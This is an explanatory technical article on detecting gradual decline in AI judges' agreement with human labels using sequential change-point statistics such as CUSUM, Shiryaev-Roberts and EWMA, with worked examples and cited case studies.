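# Detecting gradual drift in AI judges with sequential change-point methods

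## The judge, the human labels and what counts as a decline

An AI judge is a model that grades the output of another AI system in place of a person. Companies use judges on customer-service conversations, clinical notes and other text produced too quickly for staff to read. A judge that matched human opinion when it was deployed may match it less well a year later, even if its scores look the same. Drift is any lasting change in how well the judge matches human opinion, whatever the cause.

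Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics for detecting such changes in data that arrive one observation at a time. Much of it grew out of factory quality control. An inspector measures a few parts from each shift and wants to stop the line soon after a machine slips out of adjustment, but not every time chance produces a few bad parts. For an AI judge, the measured parts correspond to the few items that a person has also graded, and the change point is the unknown moment when the judge's agreement with the human grades begins to decline.

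### Why people check the judge

Some automated checks, such as verifying the arithmetic of a drug dose, need only a fixed rule. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "judge" for models that apply stated criteria where checking takes interpretation, for example to decide whether a clinical note captured that the patient stopped a medicine because of its side effects. No database holds the right answer, so the best available reference is the verdict of a competent person who has read the same evidence. A judge's verdict therefore deserves trust only as far as it matches what such a person would have said.

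A judge can match human labels far less well than its operator supposes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a panel of judges at Meta that had graded the conversations of business chatbots for over a year before anyone audited it on live traffic. Luo and Gao score a judge by its net detection rate, which is the share of real defects it flags minus the share of sound conversations it flags by mistake. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. On failures that were the chatbot's own fault, the panel scored −0.022, although every component metric had looked acceptable. There was no earlier reading to compare this score with, so the audit could not show whether the panel had declined or had never worked.

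Human labels, meaning people's verdicts on items that the judge has also scored, are scarce because people can't review as many items as a judge can. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check the short texts telling viewers why the service recommends a title. During a five-week trial, the system produced hundreds of thousands of these texts a week, and people labelled about 300. At least three raters judged each of the 300, and their majority verdict became the label. Human labels are even scarcer in medicine. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges, in which 13 studies had no expert validation and the rest used a median of three experts.

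Labels also come late, because someone has to draw the sample, a rater has to read each item against its source material, and in a workflow like Meta's a more senior reviewer then has to examine disputed items. The resulting labels serve as a reference, but they can still be wrong. In an audit of urology consultations that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful.

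### A running example

As a running example, suppose a judge passes or fails 2,000 items a day, and people label 20 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. When the operator accepted the judge, it disagreed with people on 15% of items, which is the baseline disagreement rate. The operator wants to catch a decline that raises this rate to 25%, and will tolerate one false alarm a year, or one per 7,300 labels.

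The 20 daily labels contain an average of three disagreements at the baseline rate and five after the decline. One day's labels are weak evidence of which rate applies. An unchanged judge shows five or more disagreements on 17% of days, and a judge that has declined shows three or fewer on 23% of days. The decline adds about 200 verdicts a day that a person would have reversed, nearly all of them on items that nobody will label.

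The baseline has to come from the same kind of sample as the later labels. Netflix's benchmark of roughly 900 labelled texts deliberately contained slightly more failures than passes, while failures were far rarer in the system's actual output. Kong and colleagues therefore warn that their benchmark figures describe agreement on the benchmark, not defect rates on live traffic. An operator who took a baseline from such a set and then monitored live items would detect an apparent change on the first day, caused only by the difference between the samples.

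### Agreement, kappa, correlation and bias

Raw agreement is the share of labelled items on which judge and human give the same verdict, and the disagreement rate is one minus that share. Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for the matches that luck alone would bring. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human gave verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. If both pass half of all items, they would agree by chance half the time, so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

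Numeric scores allow two more measures. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores. Mean bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, so it is negative if the judge is harsher than the humans and positive if it is more lenient.

These measures can part company completely. Take eight items on a five-point scale, and a judge that at some point begins to mark everything one point lower:

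| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge at acceptance | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Judge later | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

| Measure | At acceptance | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75% | 12.5% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mean bias | 0 | −1 |

The judge ranks the eight items exactly as before, so the correlation is unchanged, but exact agreement drops from six items to one. This drop is a serious problem for an operator who uses the judge with a pass mark, but it doesn't affect one who uses the judge only to pick the better of two drafts.

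Real judges can have similar correlations with human scores and still differ in how closely they match those scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all lay between .47 and .56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from one of the harshest models. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found a milder gap among 54 judges. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also reached a kappa in the range of human raters, whose average kappa with one another was 0.801.

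Kappa has its own weakness, which matters more for monitoring. It can fall when the mix of verdicts changes, even if the judge is exactly as accurate as before. In the next table, the judge errs on 15% of the items people marked as failing and 15% of those they marked as passing in both weeks, and only the share of failing items differs.

| 200 labelled items | Even mix | Mostly good items |
|---|---|---|
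| Human verdicts: fail / pass | 100 / 100 | 20 / 180 |
| Judge passes a failed item | 15 | 3 |
| Judge fails a passed item | 15 | 27 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Kappa is almost uninformative when nearly every item gets the same verdict. *AdversaBench* (2026) compared two judges that failed nearly every item. They agreed 87% of the time but had a kappa of −0.05, because chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa from its validation table for this reason and traces the paradox of high agreement with low kappa to Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990). Kappa is still a useful check on a bare agreement percentage. Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, about 85% agreement corresponded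 to a kappa near 0.48. However, chance may not explain the whole gap, because their agreement figure excludes items that people called a tie.

Raw agreement can also hide missed failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct two sets of 100 clinical notes. In each set, a judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones, so agreement is 90%. But the judge catches 45 of the 50 unsafe notes in one set and none of the five in the other. A steady disagreement rate therefore doesn't prove that a judge still finds the failures that matter. Where failures are rare and serious, an operator should count the missed ones separately.

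### One label at a time

The disagreement rate is still the better choice for a sequential monitor, because each labelled item yields a single number, 1 if judge and human differ and 0 if they agree. With numeric scores, the operator first decides what counts as a difference, for example a gap of more than one point. If people label a random sample, the numbers behave like tosses of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.15 before the change and 0.25 after it. The monitor can update its evidence as soon as each label arrives. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose applying CUSUM, a running sum of evidence for a change, to clinicians' disagreements with a judge recorded in this form.

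Kappa cannot be computed for a single item because its formula is a ratio of quantities defined only for a batch. The operator therefore has to wait for the batch to fill before calculating it.

Even a week's batch is small, at 140 labels in the running example. At 85% agreement and 50% chance agreement, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. The standard error of the agreement is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 140), or about 0.030. Dividing by 1 − 0.50 (and treating the chance rate as known) gives a standard error of about 0.06 for kappa. Even if the judge is perfectly stable, its weekly kappa will therefore fall outside the range 0.58 to 0.82 about one week in twenty.

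The full decline to 75% agreement lowers kappa to 0.50. The difference between a good week and a bad one is then about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Halfway through a gradual decline, at 80% agreement, the difference is about one standard error, and neighbouring weeks will often differ by that much even with no change between them. To reduce the standard error of kappa to 0.02, the operator would need about 1,275 labels, or nine weeks' worth.

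### Three causes of a decline

Disagreement between the judge and the human labelers can rise because the judge changed, the labelers changed, or the material they were labeling changed. The disagreement rate alone does not show which of these happened.

The judge itself may have changed, since it is usually a hosted service whose supplier can alter its scoring by a silent update (*Who Drifted*, 2026). In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same 300 research proposals to two successive versions of the model Mistral-Small. The newer version gave 93% of them an identical score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Its written comments remained specific to each proposal, so reading them would not have revealed the change. An update of another model, Qwen, mostly shifted the whole scale, by about a third of a standard deviation towards leniency. An operator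 can correct a shifted scale by recalibrating the scores, but recalibration cannot recover distinctions that the judge has stopped making. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports a larger jump, in which the average score for one slice of eight stored outputs went from 0 to 8 to 10, out of 10, under three successive versions of a judge.

A judge's average can fall because the items have changed, even if the judge has not. Judges are better at some kinds of item than others, so the average depends on the mix. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the better answer 89.7% of the time overall, but only 59.2% of the time when the error was an omission. If another tenth of the traffic were items with such omissions, accuracy would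 fall by about three percentage points with no change in the model. These figures measure accuracy against planted errors, not agreement with people, but a change in the mix affects agreement in the same way. Netflix expects this problem because its catalogue changes constantly, so it weights the weekly sample towards new titles. In the five-week trial, the judge held up on new titles too.

The humans' standard may have changed, sometimes deliberately. At Netflix, experts rewrite the guidelines when the weekly review keeps finding a kind of bad text that the criteria miss, and the raters begin to fail texts they would have passed the month before. A judge still using the old rubric then disagrees with them more often, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. Human labelling can also get better. According to Luo and Gao, the net detection rate of Meta's human reviewers rose by 0.11 to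 0.16 over four and a half months as guidelines and training improved. Standards can also drift unintentionally. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a large school testing programme in which human scorers grew slightly more severe on short English answers over successive administrations. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales more than 400 points wide.

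Disagreements on fresh items mix all three causes. Separating them requires more evidence, such as the judge's repeated scores on an anchor set, which is a fixed group of items with stored human labels.

### How testing companies met the problem

Examination bodies had to deal with shifting standards among human raters well before language models began to grade one another. ETS (2013), the organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE, lists "rater drift" among the known faults of human scoring, meaning that raters come to apply inconsistent criteria over time. ETS then added its e-rater engine to score essays and its SpeechRater engine to score spoken answers, in each case alongside human raters.

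*Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) investigated several methods for detecting and correcting changes in the severity of both automated and human scoring. ETS also used e-rater as a steady reference for checking human scorers. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) compared e-rater with human scores by percent agreement, correlation and mean difference, and concluded that tracking the gap between the two over time helps keep the meaning of GRE writing scores consistent. Few operators of an AI judge could assume their judge is that steady today, because a supplier can replace the model overnight.

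*Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) uses Shewhart charts, which come from factory quality control. A Shewhart chart plots one statistic per batch, such as a day's average score, between two limits that usually lie three standard deviations either side of the normal level. A point outside the limits prompts an investigation. The limits are wide because people check the chart repeatedly, and narrower limits would produce too many false alarms.

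### Why a daily 5% test fails

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed, but that guarantee covers only one test. An operator who runs a new 5% test every morning on a judge that never changes has about a 50% chance of a false alarm within two weeks and should expect about 18 in a year. *What Changed?* (2026), a paper on drift detection, calls such repeated testing invalid under continuous monitoring and reports that in borderline cases it produces confident alarms that are close to random.

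In the running example, the number of disagreements is a whole number, so no cut-off gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Setting the alarm at six or more disagreements out of 20 triggers it on 6.7% of ordinary days, and setting it at seven or more triggers it on 2.2%. Even the cut-off of seven produces eight false alarms a year, and the operator allowed only one.

Pooling all the labels since acceptance and testing the total each day makes the sample larger, but repeated testing also raises the risk of a false alarm. With a two-sided 5% test after every equal batch of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% by the tenth test and 32% by the fiftieth, and it approaches certainty if testing continues indefinitely. This happens because the running total fluctuates randomly, and each test is another chance for it to fall beyond the threshold. Pooling also dilutes a late change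 with the good results that came before it. After a year at the baseline, the worse rate would have to persist for about a month before the expected total crossed the 5% threshold.

Checking several measures each week also increases the number of comparisons. Netflix raises an alert when the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average human rater on any of three measures. It applies this rule both to the whole weekly sample and to new titles alone, which makes at least six comparisons a week. No alert occurred in the five-week trial, but a full year would involve more than 300 comparisons.

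A stricter daily test reduces false alarms but is slow to detect a decline. The operator allows one false alarm a year, which is a daily probability of 1 in 365 and close to what three-standard-deviation limits give for bell-shaped data. With only 20 labels a day, however, the counts are not bell-shaped. The three-standard-deviation limit is 7.8 disagreements, and an unchanged judge reaches eight about every 169 days, about twice as often as the operator allows. The threshold therefore has to be nine. False alarms then occur about two years apart, but a judge that has declined to 25% disagreement reaches nine on only 4% of days. Detecting that decline takes an average of 24 days, or nearly 490 labels. In that time the judge issues almost 5,000 more verdicts that a person would have reversed than it would have without the decline.

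That wait is much longer than it needs to be because the test considers each day's labels separately. Four consecutive days with six, seven, five and seven disagreements don't trigger an alarm under this rule. Yet they add up to 25 disagreements in 80 labels, a total that a judge still at its baseline would produce in about one of every 5,000 four-day stretches.

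## CUSUM and the trade between delay and false alarms

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running total that carries evidence from one day to the next, so several mildly bad days can add up to an alarm. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) write in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that CUSUM corrects the "information loss" of the Shewhart chart and that the gain is largest when the change is small.

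### What one label is worth

CUSUM compares two explanations of each label. Either the judge still disagrees with people 15% of the time, or it has declined and now disagrees 25% of the time. A disagreement is more likely under the second explanation by a factor of 0.25 / 0.15, or 1.67. An agreement is less likely under it, by a factor of 0.75 / 0.85, or 0.88. The logarithms of these ratios can be added from one label to the next:

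disagreement: ln(0.25 / 0.15) = +0.511

agreement: ln(0.75 / 0.85) = −0.125

Each value is the log-likelihood ratio of one label. A disagreement counts for about four times as much as an agreement because it is rarer. At the baseline rate, a label adds an average of 0.15 × 0.511 − 0.85 × 0.125, or −0.030. After the decline, the average is +0.034. The sum therefore tends to fall until the judge declines and rise afterward.

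Hospitals use the same weights to monitor deaths and complications. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* expresses them using an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a bad outcome increase. The rise in disagreement from 15% to 25% is an odds ratio of 1.89, and entering it in the hospital formula gives the same weights, 0.511 and −0.125. The hospital formula also allows a different baseline risk for each patient. An operator who knows that judge and human often differ on long conversations could give those items a higher baseline, so that a run of them would not look like a decline in the judge.

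### The running sum and its reset

The monitor adds each label's value to the sum and replaces any negative result with zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ), starting from S₀ = 0

Here zₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of label t. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. Twelve labels show how the sum moves:

| Label | Judge and human | Change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | −0.125 | 0 (reset) |
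| 2 | disagree | +0.511 | 0.51 |
| 3 | agree | −0.125 | 0.39 |
| 4 | agree | −0.125 | 0.26 |
| 5 | agree | −0.125 | 0.14 |
| 6 | agree | −0.125 | 0.01 |
| 7 | agree | −0.125 | 0 (reset) |
| 8 | disagree | +0.511 | 0.51 |
| 9 | disagree | +0.511 | 1.02 |
| 10 | agree | −0.125 | 0.90 |
| 11 | disagree | +0.511 | 1.41 |
| 12 | agree | −0.125 | 1.28 |

Five agreements in a row cancel the increase in the sum from the single disagreement at label 2. The three disagreements between labels 8 and 11 are close enough together to leave the sum at 1.28, still far below any sensible threshold.

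The reset keeps a long period of good performance from delaying the detection of a later decline. Without it, the total would be near −217 after a year at the baseline, and if the judge then declined, it would take about 6,400 labels, or most of another year, to bring the total back to zero. The reset also accounts for not knowing when the change happened. Wang and Xie (2022) show in *Sequential change-point detection* that the running sum equals the largest total that any starting point would give. The monitor needs to store only that one number, and after an alarm the last reset serves as an estimate of when the decline began.

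The four days of six, seven, five and seven disagreements that the daily test missed add 1.31, 1.95, 0.68 and 1.95 to the sum, for a total of 5.89. A threshold of about 5.2 gives the operator one false alarm a year, so CUSUM would have raised an alarm by the fourth day.

### Counting false alarms

The average run length is the expected number of labels until an alarm when nothing has changed. The operator in the running example wants it to be 7,300, or one year of labels. If the operator restarts the monitor at zero after each false alarm, the false-alarm rate is the reciprocal of the average run length.

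Without drift, CUSUM run lengths vary widely and roughly follow an exponential distribution, like waiting times for a rare accident. If the average run length is one year, the chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 63% in a given year and about 8% in a given month.

The probability of false alarm is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm when nothing has changed. For CUSUM with a fixed threshold, this probability is 1, because an unlucky run of labels will eventually push the sum over the threshold. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* therefore sets the probability for a fixed number of cases. It simulates many sequences of that length without a change, records the highest value of the sum in each, and picks the threshold that only the desired share of sequences exceeds. In the running example, the operator would need an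 average run length of about 142,000 labels to keep the chance of a false alarm over a year to 5%.

*Quickest Change Detection*, a survey chapter by Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), uses the term in a third way. When the time of the change is random with a known distribution, the probability of false alarm is the chance that the alarm comes before the change. Few operators could supply such a distribution for their judge, so the average run length is the more practical target.

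### Lorden's delay, Pollak's delay and what "optimal" means

The delay depends on where the sum stands when the change arrives. If the sum is already at 3 because of a few chance disagreements, the alarm will come sooner than if it is at zero. Theorists therefore judge a monitor by its worst case, which they define in two ways. With τ for the label at which the alarm comes and ν for the last label before the change, the definitions are:

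Lorden: the largest value, over every ν and every possible history of labels up to ν, of E[(τ − ν)⁺ | history]

Pollak: the largest value, over every ν, of E[τ − ν | τ > ν]

Lorden's delay is calculated for the least helpful history before the change. Pollak's delay is an average over the histories that had not already produced a false alarm, so it can't exceed Lorden's. For a CUSUM that starts at zero, the worst case under both definitions is a change that arrives while the sum is at zero.

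Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that no rule with the same average run length does appreciably better as that run length grows very large. Page's CUSUM is one of them. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that CUSUM is optimal even when the average run length is not large. Among all rules with at least a given average run length, it has the smallest worst-case delay in Lorden's sense, apart from a small technical adjustment to the reset that Xie and colleagues describe.

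These theorems assume that the labels are independent, the change is sudden, and both disagreement rates are known exactly. An operator can't fully verify these assumptions. Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM loses its optimality when the true distributions differ from the assumed ones.

### A safe threshold and a calibrated one

The Shiryaev-Roberts rule, a close relative of CUSUM, leads to a threshold that is certain to be high enough. CUSUM takes the best of all possible starting points, while Shiryaev-Roberts adds their likelihood ratios together:

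Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Lₜ, starting from R₀ = 0

Lₜ is 1.67 for a disagreement and 0.88 for an agreement. After the twelve labels in the table, R is about 28.

When nothing has changed, Lₜ averages exactly 1, because 0.15 × (0.25 / 0.15) + 0.85 × (0.75 / 0.85) = 0.25 + 0.75. R therefore grows by an average of one per label, and its expected value at an alarm equals the expected number of labels until that alarm. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so R is at least e^h when CUSUM reaches h, and CUSUM's average run length is therefore at least e^h. Setting h to ln(7,300), or 8.9, guarantees at most one false alarm a year on average. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) extends this reasoning to data whose distribution is only partly specified.

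The guarantee is very conservative. At a threshold of 8.9, the actual average run length is about 314,000 labels, or 43 years, although the operator asked for only one year. The threshold is therefore higher than the operator needs, which slows detection.

Siegmund's approximation gives a more realistic threshold. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it because of its simplicity. The approximation allows for overshoot, the amount by which the sum jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. For bell-shaped data the correction adds 1.166 standard deviations to the threshold. Adapted to log-likelihood ratios, the formula becomes:

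average run length ≈ (e^b − b − 1) / 0.0298, where b = h + 1.166 × 0.227

The 0.0298 is the average fall per label at the baseline rate, and 0.227 is the standard deviation of one label's contribution. An average run length of 7,300 requires b to be 5.41. The overshoot correction lowers the threshold h from 5.41 to about 5.15. A more accurate calculation for yes-or-no labels gives 5.17.

A Markov chain gives the average run length without approximation, a method that goes back to Brook and Evans (1972), cited in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016). Each possible value of the sum is a state, and the chances of moving between states give a set of equations for the expected time until an alarm. Rounding the weights to whole numbers makes the calculation easy and lets a supervisor keep the chart on paper. Suppose each disagreement adds 4 points, each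 agreement subtracts 1, and the alarm comes at 40. The sum then has only 40 possible values below the alarm, and the equations give an average run length of 7,770 labels.

The next table shows the trade between delay and false alarms for the original weights. The delays are averages for a decline to 25% that occurs when the sum is at zero.

| Threshold | Average run length | Delay |
|---|---|---|
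| 4.0 | 2,170 labels (3.6 months) | 97 labels (4.8 days) |
| 5.17 | 7,300 labels (1 year) | 131 labels (6.6 days) |
| 5.85 | 14,600 labels (2 years) | 151 labels (7.6 days) |
| 8.1 | 142,000 labels (19 years) | 218 labels (11 days) |
| 8.9 | 314,000 labels (43 years) | 241 labels (12 days) |

The daily test with a cut-off of nine disagreements takes 24 days to detect the same decline, with false alarms two years apart. At that false-alarm rate, CUSUM takes less than eight days. At the one false alarm a year that the operator accepts, CUSUM takes 6.6 days. In that time the judge issues about 1,300 extra verdicts that a person would have reversed, compared with almost 5,000 under the daily test. The average delay is closer to 120 labels when the sum has been running for a while, because it is then usually somewhat above zero.

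Reducing false alarms adds little delay. Doubling the time between them means raising the threshold by about ln 2, or 0.69, so detecting drift takes 20 more labels, or one more day. If investigating an alarm takes the team a week, the extra day may well be worth it.

The Shiryaev-Roberts rule can also be used as a monitor on its own. With a threshold of about 6,050 on R, its average run length is again 7,300 labels. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak derived a rule from the same family that is almost optimal for his own measure of delay. Wang and Xie report that Shiryaev-Roberts is exactly optimal for a delay that averages over change times instead of taking the worst one. In the limit of rare false alarms, the leading term of the delay is the same for CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, so an operator has little reason to replace one with the other.

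### The delay law

The average delay of a good monitor follows a simple approximate law:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per label

The information per label, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average amount that one label adds to the log-likelihood ratio after the change. For a change from 15% to 25%, it is 0.25 × 0.511 − 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.0338.

The law follows from Wald's identity, which Veeravalli and Banerjee use in their analysis of delay. By this identity, the expected total at the alarm equals the average gain per label times the expected number of labels. A sum that gains 0.0338 per label on average and has to reach ln(7,300) = 8.9 therefore needs about 8.9 / 0.0338 = 263 labels, or 13 days at 20 labels a day.

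A smaller decline takes far longer to detect. If the disagreement rate rises from 15% to 20%, each disagreement adds only 0.288 to the CUSUM and each agreement subtracts 0.061, so the information per label is 0.0090. The law then gives a delay of 984 labels, or 49 days. Information per label grows roughly with the square of the change in the disagreement rate, so halving that change multiplies the delay by almost four.

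| Decline | Information per label | Delay by the law | Delay with a calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% to 25% | 0.0338 | 263 labels (13 days) | 131 labels (6.6 days) |
| 15% to 20% | 0.0090 | 984 labels (49 days) | about 355 labels (18 days) |

The calibrated delays are much shorter than those the law gives. This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, who give the same expression as a lower bound for any monitor, because the bound holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms. At one false alarm a year, the terms that the limit leaves out are as large as those it keeps. The law is useful for comparing designs, for example to see how much longer a smaller decline would take to detect, but an operator who needs the delay in days should calculate it directly or simulate it.

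Under the same law, going from one false alarm a year to one every ten years increases the numerator by 2.3, or about a quarter. Doubling the number of daily labels halves the delay in days.

### Moving averages

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, tracks the disagreement rate directly and gives recent labels more weight:

Eₜ = (1 − λ) Eₜ₋₁ + λ xₜ

Here xₜ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and λ sets how quickly old labels lose weight. With λ at 0.01 and a starting average of 15%, one disagreement raises the average to 15.85% and one agreement lowers it to 14.85%. In the long run, an unchanged judge's average varies around 15% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A limit three standard deviations above 15% is 22.6%. After the judge's disagreement rate rises to 25%, the expected average takes about 142 labels to reach that limit.

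The average is easy to explain to colleagues because it estimates the current disagreement rate, whereas a CUSUM value of 3.2 does not. Its weakness is inertia. If the average happens to be at 12% when the judge declines, it has further to climb, whereas CUSUM's reset limits how far a good run can set it back. The operator also has to choose λ, using a small value to detect small changes and a larger one to detect abrupt changes. A limit of three standard deviations is only a convention, so, as with CUSUM, the operator has to simulate how often an unchanged judge would cross it.

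### When the decline is smaller than expected

The operator has to choose what size of decline to detect before starting the monitor. Suppose the chart is designed for a disagreement rate of 25%, but the judge's rate rises only to 20%. Each label then adds an average of 0.20 × 0.511 − 0.80 × 0.125, or +0.002, so the sum has almost no upward trend. Dividing 8.9 by 0.002 gives an estimated delay of more than 4,000 labels.

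That division is misleading. The sum fluctuates by far more than 0.002 per label, and the reset keeps it from falling far below zero, so chance alone will bring it to the threshold fairly soon. With the calibrated threshold of 5.17, the average delay is about 410 labels, or 20 days. This is three times the delay at 25%, but only 15% longer than the delay of a chart designed for 20%.

A simulation in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, by Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, includes the same situation. A performance measure with a standard deviation of 0.05 dropped from 0.86 to 0.83, or by 0.6 standard deviations. The chart subtracts a fixed allowance from each day's deviation, and in one setting this allowance was also 0.6 standard deviations. The average daily contribution after the drop was therefore zero, yet the chart raised an alarm after an average of 26.5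 days. With an allowance of 1 standard deviation, the sum tended to fall even after the drop, and the delay grew to 184 days. False alarms also became rarer, about 8,200 days apart instead of 404, but that explains only part of the longer delay.

The running example shows the same pattern. Both charts in the next table have an average run length of 7,300 labels at the 15% baseline.

| True disagreement rate | Chart designed for 25% | Chart designed for 20% |
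|---|---|---|
| 18% | about 970 labels | about 740 labels |
| 20% | about 410 labels | about 355 labels |
| 25% | 131 labels | about 145 labels |

For this chart, the average contribution turns positive at 19.7%. Below that rate, the sum tends to fall and detection depends increasingly on chance. Designing for 20% delays detection by 14 labels, less than a day, if the decline is large, and shortens the delay by much more if the decline is small. An operator unsure of the size should therefore design for the smallest decline worth acting on.

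Another remedy is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different decline. Each added CUSUM is another chance for a false alarm, so the operator has to raise the thresholds to keep the overall rate at one a year. Wang and Xie describe parallel CUSUMs, adaptive versions that estimate the new rate as they go, and the generalised likelihood ratio procedure, which searches over both the starting point and the size of the change. The likelihood ratio procedure needs more computing as the record grows, although this hardly matters at 20 labels a day.

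### When the baseline is wrong

An error in the baseline does more damage. The operator can only estimate the baseline disagreement rate from the labels collected at acceptance. With 200 labels and an estimate of 15%, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 17.5%.

If the true disagreement rate is 17.5%, a label from an unchanged judge contributes −0.014 on average instead of −0.030. The sum then falls back to zero more slowly after a chance rise, and the average run length of the calibrated chart drops from 7,300 labels to roughly 1,250. The operator gets a false alarm about every two months instead of the planned one a year. Each will look like a real decline, because recent labels show more disagreement than the recorded baseline.

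An error in the other direction is harder to notice. If the true baseline is 12.5%, a ten-point rise to 22.5% takes about 205 labels to detect instead of 131, but false alarms are more than ten years apart, so the operator has no reason to suspect that the monitor is slow.

Adding acceptance labels helps only gradually. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 1,275 labels, or 64 days at the normal rate. Even then, a baseline one point too low cuts the average run length to about 3,350 labels, less than half what the operator intended.

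*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) applies CUSUM to models used in mobile networks. It proves that, under its assumptions, the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold. In its experiments, however, short calibration periods led to more false alarms than this guarantee allowed. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) observes that most researchers fix the false alarm rate at one given pre-change distribution. He studies the reverse problem, in which the user sets the acceptable delay for a given change and the procedure minimises false alarms.

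A monitor can also work without a recorded baseline. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, split the sequence of yes-or-no results at every possible point and compare the two sides with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for a difference between two proportions. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using simulations at a rate of 50%, the most demanding case, so it is conservative at other rates. A monitor designed for an average run length of 500 achieved 512 when the true rate was 20% and 589 when it was 10%. Ross and colleagues found that the method performed comparably to a CUSUM given the exact rates before and after the change.

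The method still needs labels from before the change. If the judge declines in its first week, there are few earlier labels to compare with the later ones. A recorded baseline works better in that case, provided that the operator based it on enough labels.

### Trials on medical imaging models

Medical imaging researchers have tested CUSUM on AI models that read X-rays and mammograms. Besides their simulated measure, Prathapan and colleagues monitored a mammography model that had won a public competition. They measured its specificity, the share of cancer-free examinations it classified correctly, on 12,800 archived examinations, one per patient. Each run had 60 days of 100 original examinations a day, followed by 60 days with images smoothed by a filter, as might happen if a clinic changed its software. The filter raised specificity from 0.837 to 0.876, or about 1.5 standard deviations of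 the daily figure. They used a chart that could detect both increases and decreases, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with a new random selection of examinations each time.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Allowance (standard deviations) | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 4 | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
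| 5 | 1 | 8.9 days | no false alarms seen |

One extra day of delay more than tripled the time between false alarms, much as the theory predicts. The longest of these times, 14,979 days, is a rough estimate, because the 1,000 runs contained at most 60,000 days before the change and the average is therefore based on about four false alarms. The change was also sudden, and the daily sample was five times as large as in the running example. A later paper, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), reports similar figures, with an average delay of no more than five days and 293 days between false alarms for a change of 1.5 standard deviations.

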